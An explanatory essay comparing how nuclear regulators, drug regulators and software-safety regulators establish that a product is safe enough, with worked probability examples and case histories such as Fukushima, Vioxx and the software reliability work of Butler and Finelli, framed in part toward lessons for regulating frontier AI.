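Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 assumes that the failure of one generator makes the failure of the other no more likely. This is doubtful, because they may share a contaminated fuel supply, a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both, or a basement that floods. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Suppose that 5 percent of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both, and that the rest are independent. The chance of losing both to a shared cause is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001, and the chance of two independent failures coinciding is 0.019 × 0.019, or about 0.00036. The total chance of losing both is then about 0.00136 instead of 0.0004, which raises the frequency of core damage to about 4.1 in a million a year.

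A shared cause behind one failure in 20 more than triples the risk. It also makes a third generator much less useful. Adding one would cut the risk fifty-fold if all failures were independent, but only from 4.1 to about 3.0 in a million if the common cause disables all three. The owner would do better to buy a different make of generator and put it on higher ground.

The 5 percent is also the hardest number to estimate. Plants test their generators regularly, so the 2 percent can be estimated from thousands of attempted starts. Simultaneous failures are rare, so analysts have to pool records from many plants and decide which past events could happen at the one they are studying.

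Blackouts also show how PRA and experience have corrected the deterministic list. The original design-basis accidents did not include a total loss of power, because the single-failure criterion lets designers assume that one generator will start. The NRC later added requirements for a total loss of power and for the case in which the control rods fail to shut the reactor down. The agency explains in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from July 2026, that it added them when lessons from operating plants revealed the risks.

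### How small is small enough

A result of 4.1 in a million is hard to judge without a comparison. In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals that limit the risk from a plant to a small fraction of the risks its neighbours already face. For an average person living within about a mile, the added risk of death soon after a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the added risk of fatal cancer should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

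When the NRC worked out the numbers, about one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year. The first goal allows a thousandth of that risk, or about one in two million a year. The corresponding figure for cancer is about one in 500,000.

Calculating deaths requires modelling the weather, the evacuation and the effects of radiation, so engineers mostly use two simpler benchmarks. Core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactive material before neighbours can evacuate should occur less than once in 100,000 years. A plant that meets the release benchmark also meets the goal for limiting quick deaths, provided such a release would kill fewer than one in 20 of the people living closest. The blackout in the example would use up about 4 percent of the core-damage allowance, which is tolerable for one accident path among hundreds.

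The goals and benchmarks mostly guide decisions about changes to plants and are not the legal test of adequate protection. They are also less demanding than they sound, because the risk adds up across reactors. The United States has just over 90 reactors, so if each exactly met the core-damage benchmark, core damage would occur about once a century. At the same rate, it would occur about every 23 years among the world's roughly 440 reactors.

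The benchmarks also depend on the reactor's design. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes them as surrogate measures for use with light-water reactors, the ordinary water-cooled type. "Core damage" is hard to apply to some newer designs because their fuel is liquid even in normal operation.

### How the estimates have held up

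The first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant was WASH-1400, also called the Reactor Safety Study, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied two plants and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The study's summary compared the danger to the public with the danger from meteorites, but this did not persuade critics.

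*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, credits the study with turning attention from the worst accidents engineers had planned for to unlikely sequences they had not. But the report also notes that the reliability data were uncertain and that the study overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing equipment. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the study's methods were sound but that it greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group could not say whether the estimate for core melting was too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

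Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open, letting coolant drain away. The operators misread their instruments, thought the system held too much water, and cut back the emergency pumps that were cooling the core. The containment building held, and little radioactive material escaped.

The accident both supported PRA and exposed its limits. As Guerra and Khlaaf point out, WASH-1400 had ranked this type of accident, a small leak that people mishandle, among the most probable. Regulators had spent most of their effort on large pipe breaks. But the accident also showed that nobody could estimate a plant's risk from its hardware alone. Analysts had mostly considered operators who failed to act, while the operators at Three Mile Island had turned down equipment that was working. Afterwards the NRC took PRA more seriously, and the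 industry put far more work into training, control rooms and what it now calls safety culture.

Fukushima is a harsher test because it was a station blackout, the same accident as in the worked example. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the site, which was designed for less than six. It flooded the basements and disabled nearly all the diesel generators and much of the switchgear that would have carried their power. Three reactor cores melted, and workers did not restore grid power for more than a week because the disaster had also wrecked roads and power lines.

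The earthquake and its tsunami caused the loss of the grid, the loss of the generators and the delay in restoring power, which the blackout calculation treats as independent. A good PRA would have included a tsunami as an initiating event with its own event tree. But analysts would still have had to estimate how often a 14-metre wave hits a coast where the last comparable one may have been in 869.

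The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If the true rate of core damage were one in 10,000 per reactor-year, we would expect about two melted cores. Five have melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. The three at Fukushima had one cause, so they could be counted as a single accident, which would make the total three. At a rate of one in 10,000, chance alone would produce three or more accidents about a third of the time. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the sort of figure analysts often calculate for newer plants, the chance of three or more would be about one in 900.

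Averaged over every reactor so far, the accident record is compatible with the NRC's benchmark but not with the lower risk estimates. Defenders of Western plants would leave out Chernobyl, whose design no Western regulator would have licensed, while critics would add smaller accidents, such as the partial meltdown near Detroit in 1966. There have been too few accidents to settle the argument.

### Whether anyone can know in advance

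John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol and author of *Rational Accidents* (2024), starts from the problem that meltdowns are too rare to provide enough data. To show with 95 percent confidence that a design melts down less than once in 100,000 years, an operator would need about 300,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. All the world's reactors together would take almost 700 years to accumulate that many, even if they all shared one design. Since nobody can test for reliability this high, engineers have to infer it from models and from tests of parts.

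Downer objects that the inference depends on an enormous number of judgements about whether the test resembles reality and whether the model includes everything that matters. Most of these judgements are good. That is enough for an ordinary machine such as a car, where an error that shows up once in 10,000 years makes no difference, but such an error can account for all of the risk from a reactor. Some accidents will therefore happen because experts reasonably believed something false, and no amount of diligence beforehand would have caught every such belief.

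He accepts that airliners are extraordinarily reliable, but he thinks their makers achieved this by learning from experience. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, investigators study every crash, and manufacturers change their designs slowly so that old lessons still apply. Reactors are few and varied, and society can't tolerate many accidents to learn from.

Engineers can fairly reply that many of them never claimed a PRA's overall risk estimate was a prediction. George Apostolakis, an engineer who later became an NRC commissioner, argued in 2004 that risk assessments should inform decisions alongside traditional safety analysis, not be their only basis. A PRA is most useful for finding a plant's weakest points, and it can do that even if the overall estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. Plants have safety margins and layered barriers because the analysts may have missed something.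 Engineers can also learn without waiting for a meltdown, because pumps fail and plants have near misses every year, and each is a small test of the model.

They also say that Fukushima was a failure to use the method. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible and had not acted on the result. Downer replies that after any disaster, someone can find the wrong assumption and promise to correct it, but this does not help anyone find the next wrong assumption before a disaster.

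Downer seems right about the total, and the engineers seem right about the ranking. How much this matters depends on how the regulator uses the number. An error in the PRA reduces safety slightly if the plant must survive its design-basis accidents whatever the PRA shows, but it can do much more damage if a low calculated risk lets the applicant leave out a safeguard.

### What the NRC now asks for

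The US government is changing the evidence that a reactor needs. A 2019 law required the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit any type of reactor, and the ADVANCE Act of 2024 required it to make reviews more efficient. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations in Executive Order 14300, including thresholds based on data so that safety assessments would concentrate on "credible, realistic risks".

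The first large result was Part 53, an optional licensing route that took effect in April 2026. The older rules list general design criteria, written mainly for water-cooled reactors. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that Part 53 drops this list and has applicants assess how their own design could fail. Applicants no longer have to design for single failures as the older rules require if they can show layered protection by other means, such as a core that cools itself naturally. They still can't rely on only one feature or human action for events outside the design basis.

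Applicants must still analyse at least one design-basis accident and show that it would not give a person near the site more than 25 rem of radiation in two hours, about 40 times what an average American receives in a year. Beyond that, they propose their own risk measures and targets, and the NRC decides whether these are acceptable. In August 2026, four months after the rule took effect, the agency was still collecting comments on its draft guidance, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*.

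K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as central under Part 53, whereas its earlier role was largely complementary. An applicant will use it to decide which equipment needs the strictest quality controls and how much emergency planning the plant requires. A full PRA is not compulsory, because eCFR's *Analysis requirements* also allows other systematic evaluations of risk, or a combination of methods.

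In July 2026 the NRC proposed adding some of this to its older rules. The proposal would classify events as within or beyond the design basis according to how often the initiating event occurs, and it would allow less pessimistic analysis of the rarer group. Applicants could exclude some events that no regulation specifically covers if they find that those events are not credible. The blackout and shutdown-failure requirements would stay.

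This method is tidier than the inherited list, but it relies most on frequency estimates where they are least reliable. Analysts can reliably estimate how often a plant loses grid power, but the frequency of a very large flood is much harder to estimate. If an analyst wrongly places such a flood below the threshold, it will get less attention than it would under a crude rule that assumes it happens. According to draft guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission plans to require equipment to withstand rarer hazards if its failure would do more harm. That is a sensible correction, but it depends on the same hazard estimates.

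Critics sometimes underestimate the case for reform. A rule about zirconium tubes in water is of little use to a designer who uses neither, and until Part 53 such designers had to request exemptions one at a time. Pessimistic assumptions can also lead a company to spend money on unrealistic accidents that it could have spent on likelier ones. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the July proposal removes "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The agency estimates that the proposal would save up to $1.86 billion.

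Farag, Vedros and Smith (2026) work for Aalo Atomics, which is developing a small sodium-cooled reactor. In *The Pathway to Licensing*, they found that for a low-power test reactor, assuming the worst plausible accident and showing that it was tolerable gave regulators most of what they needed. For a commercial plant with several interacting systems, they found that the same approach risked being far too cautious or internally inconsistent, and that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) was worth the effort.

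Guerra and Khlaaf argue that AI companies' demand for electricity and talk of an AI race with China have become the excuse for weakening safety rules that survived the Cold War. The executive order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor of any type, even if the design has no safety record. An earlier order put the agency's rulemaking under White House oversight, which they think ended the agency's independence in practice.

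Guerra and Khlaaf object most to the order's claim that relying on the linear no-threshold model is unscientific. The model holds that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose and that no dose is entirely safe. They reply that international scientific bodies have repeatedly examined the alternatives and kept the model, because the evidence at low doses doesn't support a better one. The dispute matters for PRA because its last step estimates how many deaths a release of radiation would cause. If the NRC assumed that small doses were harmless, the calculated risk of every plant would fall, even though the plants themselves had not changed.

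So far the agency has targeted a related principle, that owners should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even below the legal limits. Part 53 does not use the phrase. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* reports that Nieh defended removing it from the regulations more widely, arguing that it gave companies an open-ended expectation to meet.

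Two changes since then could have opposite effects on how well safety is shown. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets applicants use test data from demonstration reactors run under the Energy and War Departments. They must identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026). This could improve the evidence, because new designs badly need operating data. In November the agency limited its independent advisory committee's reviews to novel or safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). In 1956 the committee had advised that there was too little information to be sure the Detroit reactor could run at its site without danger to the public, and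 ten years later some of the reactor's fuel melted. A regulator that replaces fixed rules with applicants' own calculations would seem to need more outside scrutiny of those calculations.

The worry is that the NRC is relying more on PRA to show that reactors are safe just as it begins to license designs with little failure data. None of this shows that the new rules are unsafe. No plant licensed under Part 53 has run long enough to provide evidence, and at the accident rates in question, that would take centuries.

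### What the calculation needs

Both methods depend on known physics. The loss-of-coolant codes work because engineers can write equations for boiling water and heated zirconium and check them in a furnace or a small reactor. This knowledge is tied to particular materials. Farag and colleagues recount that Aalo switched to uranium dioxide, a common fuel, because it was easier to obtain, and that the switch changed which historical data and licensing precedents the company could use.

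PRA also needs failure data for components, which comes from years of records on many similar parts doing the same job. A generator that started 980 times in 1,000 attempts will probably do about as well next year. That record would be much less informative if the manufacturer rebuilt the generator from scratch every few months.

Showing that a reactor is safe requires a defined site. Because a reactor stays in one place, the applicant can study the faults, floods and storms there and count the people who live nearby. Fukushima shows that such a study can still go wrong even when the location is known.

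Finally, it must be possible to list the initiating events. NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, draft guidance for applicants, starts the analysis with this list, and any event missing from it adds nothing to the calculated risk. The approach works for pipe breaks, pump failures and storms, which are not deliberate, but it works poorly for sabotage, because a person who looks for the weakest safeguard has no failure rate. The NRC therefore leaves deliberate attack out of the accident frequencies and instead requires plants to defend against a specified attacking force. Many of the harms that people fear most from frontier models begin with a deliberate attack.

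## How clinical trials show that a drug works and is safe enough

Nobody can calculate what a new drug will do to a patient, so drug companies give it to a few people at first and later to thousands, and compare what happens to them with what happens to similar people who didn't take it.

Drugs need to be tested in trials because expert predictions about them are unreliable. A drug that enters human trials has a 6.7 percent chance of reaching the market, according to Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which uses industry data from 2014 to 2023. Every one of those drugs had looked promising enough for a company to pay for trials. Some failed because the company changed its strategy or a competitor got there first. But *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026), a review of six decades of published figures, attributed 77 percent of failures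 to biology, meaning that the drug was toxic, didn't work, or didn't reach the right part of the body in the right amount. Biology's true share may be higher, because the other 23 percent includes failures that companies never explained.

### Before the first human dose

A company first tests the compound on cells and proteins in the laboratory to check whether it binds to its intended target, damages DNA or disturbs the electrical currents that time the heartbeat. Its scientists then give increasing doses to animals, usually a rodent and a larger species such as dogs or monkeys, and examine their organs afterwards. They convert the highest dose that did not harm the animals into an equivalent human dose, and typically start human trials at a tenth of that or less.

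Animal tests are poor predictors of how drugs affect people. Filipova and colleagues cite an estimate that these tests identify only 19 percent of serious side effects in humans. Several of these researchers work for groups that campaign against animal experiments, and the failure rate in people doesn't show how many dangerous compounds the animal tests kept out of human trials. Still, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) provides further evidence. It covers 83 drug therapies that researchers had tested on small rodents with acute injuries, and only three won approval as new drugs for the use tested.

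Animal tests sometimes fail badly to predict how people will react to a drug. In March 2006 six healthy volunteers at a London hospital took the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and arthritis. They received one five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. Within hours all six had a violent immune reaction and their organs began to fail, though they survived. Staff had dosed them minutes apart, so nobody could learn from the first man's reaction before treating the last. European regulators now expect companies to treat one volunteer and wait before they treat the next.

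In the United States, a company must send the FDA an investigational new drug application before testing a drug in people. The application contains the animal results, manufacturing details, the trial plan and any earlier data from people, according to the FDA's *Step 3*. The agency can delay or stop the trial with a clinical hold if the risk to volunteers is unreasonable, the investigators are unqualified, the material for volunteers is misleading, or the application doesn't give enough information about the risks. Holds are rare. The agency more often sends comments on the trial's design, which the company can ignore if the trial meets federal standards.

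In its 1987 *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the FDA limited its review of the earliest trials to the safety of the people in them. It accepted that some poorly designed studies would go ahead, because it did not want to obstruct research so early.

### Three phases

Phase 1 is mainly about dose. Under the eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, researchers generally give the drug to 20 to 80 people to study how the body processes it and which side effects appear as the dose rises. The participants are usually healthy volunteers, but cancer drugs are often too toxic for healthy people, so researchers test those drugs on patients.

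In many cancer trials, doctors treat three patients at each dose. If none has a severe reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more get the same dose. The doctors stop raising the dose once two patients at the same dose have had severe reactions.

In phase 2, researchers give the drug to patients with the disease, usually no more than several hundred, and look for signs that it works and for common short-term side effects. Many of these trials can stop early if the drug shows too little benefit. For example, researchers may hope that a new cancer drug will shrink tumours in 30 percent of patients, when an existing treatment does so in 10 percent. Under one standard design, they treat ten patients and stop if the drug works in at most one. Otherwise they continue to a total of 29 patients and look for at least six successes in all. If the drug's true success rate is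 10 percent, they will stop after the first ten patients about three times in four. If it is 30 percent, they will wrongly stop at that point about one time in seven.

Phase 3 trials are larger, with several hundred to several thousand patients, and usually last one to four years. They supply most of the safety data and include the pivotal trials. An independent committee reviews the results at planned points. It can recommend stopping a trial if the drug is doing harm, if it is so clearly beneficial that withholding it would be wrong, or if it is unlikely to succeed. In May 2025 BioWorld reported that such a committee had recommended ending a trial of vilobelimab, a treatment for a painful skin disease, after analysing the first 30 patients. The committee saw no safety problem but thought the trial was unlikely to succeed.

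Here is what happens to 1,000 drugs at the pass rates that Norstella reports:

| Stage | Main question | Usual number of people | Share that pass | Drugs left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | What dose can people tolerate? | 20 to 80 | 47% | 470 |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work in patients? | Up to several hundred | 28% | 132 |
| Phase 3 | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | Several hundred to several thousand | 55% | 72 |
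| Regulator's review | Does the evidence meet the legal test? | No new patients | 92% | 67 |

The FDA's website still gives older, rounded success rates of about 70 percent for phase 1, 33 percent for phase 2 and 25 to 30 percent for phase 3. Multiplied together, these give roughly the same overall rate, but more of the failures come late, when they are most expensive.

The FDA turns down few applications because companies abandon most weak drugs before they apply. Companies know what the FDA will ask for, and a phase 3 trial costs too much to run on a drug that will probably fail it. Most of the veto's effect therefore comes before the agency uses it. The 92 percent approval rate covers only the drugs that remain after the required trials have eliminated about 93 percent of the candidates.

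The Phase 1 success rate fell from above 75 percent in 2006–2008 to below 40 percent in later years, partly because companies now measure early biological signs of effect and drop drugs sooner. IQVIA (2026), a firm that sells drug industry data, reports that success rates across all stages are now holding steady.

IQVIA puts the recent phase 1 success rate of small companies' AI-enabled drug programmes at 75 percent. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that molecules from companies built around AI succeeded 80 to 90 percent of the time in phase 1 but only about 40 percent in phase 2, which is close to the historical norm. That sample was only around 60 molecules. If the pattern holds, software is now good at designing molecules that behave well in the body, but nobody can yet predict whether acting on a given target will help patients.

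### What makes the comparison fair

Many patients get better without treatment, and others get worse whatever treatment they receive. If 70 of 100 people recover after taking a drug, we learn very little about its effect unless we know how many would have recovered anyway. A controlled trial therefore compares them with a second group that receives a placebo (a dummy treatment) or the best existing drug.

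The groups must also be alike, which is hard to achieve. In the 1980s and 1990s, many studies found less heart disease among women who took hormones after menopause than among women who didn't. But the women who took hormones tended to be richer and healthier to begin with. The Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned about 16,600 women to hormones or a placebo. Its results, published in 2002, showed no protection and slightly more heart disease in the hormone group.

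Random assignment works because a coin toss is unrelated to a patient's wealth, genes or diet. In a large trial, the groups will be similar on average, even in ways nobody has measured or thought of. Any difference in results must then come from the drug, from chance, or from something that happened after the assignment. Researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. They don't need a theory of the disease to do this, which is the main reason drug approval can work without one.

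Blinding hides who received which treatment, to reduce bias after patients have been assigned. Patients who know they received the real drug may report feeling better. Doctors who know may look harder for improvement or give extra care. In a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, two groups of neurologists examined the same patients, but only one group knew who had received which treatment. That group saw a benefit from one of the treatments that the other group didn't find.

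Finally, researchers have to decide beforehand which outcome they will judge the drug by. If a drug does nothing and they check 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they have a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one apparent effect. They therefore name a primary endpoint, such as death within a year.

The same problem arises when researchers divide patients into subgroups. In a 1988 trial of about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, aspirin clearly saved lives. To show how misleading subgroups can be, the researchers split the patients by star sign, and aspirin appeared useless for Geminis and Libras.

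### How many people a trial needs

The size of a trial depends on its significance level and its power. The significance level is the risk of seeing a difference when the drug has no effect, and researchers usually set it at 5 percent. A two-sided level covers differences in either direction, so at 5 percent, a drug with no effect has a 2.5 percent chance of looking helpful. Power is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, usually 80 or 90 percent.

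Suppose that 10 percent of patients on a placebo have a heart attack within a year, and researchers hope that a drug will cut this to 7 percent. The number of patients needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two event rates, 0.10 and 0.07. The values z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution, the bell curve that describes chance variation in large groups. For a two-sided significance level of 5 percent, z₁ is 1.96, and for 90 percent power, z₂ is 1.28. So

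n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.0900 + 0.0651) / (0.03)² ≈ 10.5 × 0.1551 / 0.0009 ≈ 1,810.

The trial needs about 1,800 people per group, or 3,600 in all. This number depends heavily on the difference the trial is meant to detect, because the formula divides by the square of that difference. If the drug cut the rate only to 8.5 percent, half the hoped-for improvement, the trial would need about 7,800 people per group. A trial with 1,800 per group would have only about a one in three chance of detecting that smaller benefit.

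That happens in practice because researchers tend to be hopeful about their own treatments. *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism* examined 50 trials that mostly ended between 2016 and 2024, and half found a statistically significant effect. Industry did better, succeeding in 10 of its 15 trials. In the trials that failed, some treatments presumably did nothing and others may have helped less than the researchers had assumed, but we often can't tell which from the results.

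A successful trial can also mislead, and how often depends on which drugs companies choose to test. If half of 1,000 drugs entering phase 3 work, trials with 90 percent power would detect 450 of the 500 effective drugs and pass about 12 of the 500 ineffective ones by chance, so fewer than 3 percent of the successes would be false. But if companies skipped the earlier phases and only 10 of the 1,000 drugs worked, the same trials would pass 9 effective drugs and about 25 ineffective ones. The early phases therefore protect volunteers and also make phase 3 results more believable.

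Repeating the trial also reduces the risk of being misled by chance. A useless drug would look helpful in two independent trials only about once in 1,600 tries. This protection is a large part of what the FDA gives up when it accepts one pivotal trial, and the confirmatory evidence has to make up for the loss.

Checking the results early weakens the evidence. If the monitoring committee applied the 5 percent test at five evenly spaced points and stopped at the first success, the risk of a false result would rise from 5 percent to about 14 percent. So statisticians demand much stronger evidence for stopping early. In a common scheme with one check halfway through the trial, the committee recommends stopping for benefit only if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than about 0.5 percent of the time.

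### Harms that trials miss

A trial large enough to show that a drug works may be far too small to show that it is safe. Suppose that a drug causes liver failure in a proportion p of the people who take it. The chance that none of n people in a trial suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, set that chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

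n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, about 5,000 cases would occur if five million people later took the drug. The limit is weaker if the 3,000 includes a placebo group, since only the people who took the drug count. Downer's figure of 300,000 reactor-years without a meltdown comes from the same arithmetic.

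The rule of three applies only to harms that almost never happen without the drug. Heart attacks are common, so a few extra ones may go unnoticed. To detect a doubling of risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 with the same significance level and power as before, a trial would need about 31,000 people per group. Very few drug trials are close to that size.

Trials can also miss more common harms, as they did with rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx and designed to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. The FDA approved it in May 1999 based on trials in which about 5,000 people had taken it, with no clear sign of extra heart attacks or strokes. Most of those trials lasted months rather than years.

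Merck then ran a trial with about 8,000 patients to show that Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen, an older painkiller. Vioxx did cause fewer, but patients taking it also had about four times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the patients who took it. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx raised the rate of heart attacks or naproxen lowered it.

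Merck tested whether its arthritis drug Vioxx could also prevent growths in the bowel by giving about 2,600 people either the drug or a placebo for up to three years. Of those on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after some 80 million people had taken it. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

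The excess in the bowel trial was about 7 events per 1,000 patients a year, which is not especially rare. Researchers could have found it before approval with a long placebo-controlled trial in older people. They had some reason to look, because by 1999 scientists at the University of Pennsylvania had found that drugs of this type suppressed a substance that helps prevent clots. That finding suggested a danger but could not show how many patients the drugs would harm.

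In a 2017 *JAMA* study, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them, or 32 percent, had experienced at least one serious safety event after approval. There were 123 events in total: three withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label) and 59 public safety alerts. Half of the first events came more than four years after approval.

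Only three of the 71 products left the market, and a warning often lets doctors keep using a drug on the patients it suits, so it would be unfair to call all the approvals mistakes. But a third is a high proportion for what is probably the most demanding testing regime for any consumer product. The FDA could find these problems only because it kept collecting reports after approval.

### Approval without a known mechanism

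The FDA can approve a drug even if nobody knows how it works. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* gives the example of metformin, one of the most widely used treatments for diabetes, whose mechanism is still partly unclear. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* counts 49 drugs with unclear mechanisms among 583 FDA approvals between 2013 and 2023, or about one in 12. Under the eCFR, the label of an older drug must include a statement if its mode of action is unknown.

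Drug approval doesn't rest on the physics of failure the way reactor licensing does. A reactor applicant who couldn't explain why the core stays cool would not get a licence, however many test runs had gone well. A drug company can get approval for a pill that prevents heart attacks without knowing why it works, if trials show that it does.

Relying on a convincing explanation without a trial can be dangerous. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and they had drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. Many prescribed them, reasonably assuming that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this with two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Of 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The organizers stopped that part of the trial early.

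Knowing how a drug works is still useful because it helps companies choose what to test and helps doctors anticipate side effects. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, ignorance about AI is a reason to regulate it rather than wait. This argument has some merit, but researchers already knew how to run controlled trials when Congress required them in 1962. The British Medical Research Council had published its randomized trial of streptomycin, a tuberculosis treatment, in 1948.

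One requirement of this method is that the product stays the same. A tablet sold five years after a trial contains the same molecule as the tablet tested, and the FDA inspects factories to make sure. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that regulators can pool thousands of patients' experiences only if both the product and the experiences are similar enough to compare. Otherwise, 3,000 patients might amount to 300 small studies of different drugs, and neither the sample-size formula nor the rule of three would apply.

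For a trial's results to hold, later patients must also resemble the people in it. The match is never perfect, because researchers often exclude pregnant women, very old people and those with several illnesses. The naproxen trial left out patients who needed aspirin for their hearts, the people most at risk from Vioxx. But human biology changes slowly, so livers that can process a drug this year will still be able to process it next year. Most diseases also don't adapt to treatment. The main exceptions are infections and cancers, which can become resistant to a drug that passed every trial. People who deliberately misuse a product adapt much faster than bacteria do, and no drug trial tries to predict how they will adapt.

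The last requirement is a reasonably complete list of harms to look for. Carpenter estimates that medicine took a century or more to reach the point where doctors know what could go wrong with most drugs and can estimate how likely it is. Some harms were added to the list after disasters. Before thalidomide, companies did not routinely test drugs for birth defects. In the 1990s doctors found that Seldane, a popular hay fever drug, could cause fatal heart rhythms in people who took it with certain other medicines. Regulators now expect companies to check most new drugs for effects on heart rhythm.

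A trial can detect signs of a well-studied harm before it becomes severe, which partly overcomes the limit set by the rule of three. When a drug injures the liver badly enough to cause jaundice, roughly one patient in ten dies or needs a transplant. Two cases of such jaundice among 3,000 patients therefore suggest that the drug will cause liver failure in perhaps 1 in 15,000, a rate too low for the trial to detect directly. Doctors learned the one-in-ten ratio by following patients poisoned by earlier drugs.

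## How nuclear regulators treat software, whose failures cannot be calculated from physics

A reactor's protection system reads sensors for pressure, temperature and neutron levels. When a reading crosses a set limit, it drops the control rods and, if necessary, starts the emergency pumps. Older plants do this with relays and analogue circuits, which wear out at rates that engineers can measure. Many newer plants use computers, which are generally more reliable, but their software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear. Every copy contains the same mistake from the first day, and the software fails when some combination of readings triggers it.

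The NRC first received applications for computerized protection systems in the 1970s. Both it and its British counterpart have had to regulate these systems without being able to calculate software failures from physics.

### A billion hours

A program either handles a given input correctly or it doesn't, so it may seem odd to give it a failure rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), explained that the inputs arrive unpredictably, so the failures do too. If each input has a small chance p of triggering a fault, and the program receives K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

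1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt),

where Kp is the failure rate per hour.

Suppose a program must fail less than once in a billion hours, a common target for the most critical equipment on airliners. A program that just misses the target has a chance of about e^(−1), or 37 percent, of running for a billion hours without failing. A failure-free test of that length is therefore modest evidence that the program meets the target, although a program ten times worse would pass only about once in 22,000 tries. By the rule of three, 95 percent confidence requires three billion hours without a failure, which would take one machine 342,000 years.

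Butler and Finelli of NASA used a target ten times stricter in their example, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They expected the test to take 1.14 million years on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines.

Butler and Finelli then looked at two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear, plot how fast the program improves and extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, a program's chance of failure per input had fallen from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent by the sixth fix. They extended that trend and found that the program would meet their target after 23 fixes, but that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The later bugs take so long to find because testing finds the common ones first and leaves the rare ones.

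The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions fail independently, each once in a million runs, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. If all three fail on the same inputs, they will fail together once in a million runs, about 300,000 times as often. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. An experiment like this can refute independence but can't confirm it at the rates that matter, because confirming it would take as long as the original test.

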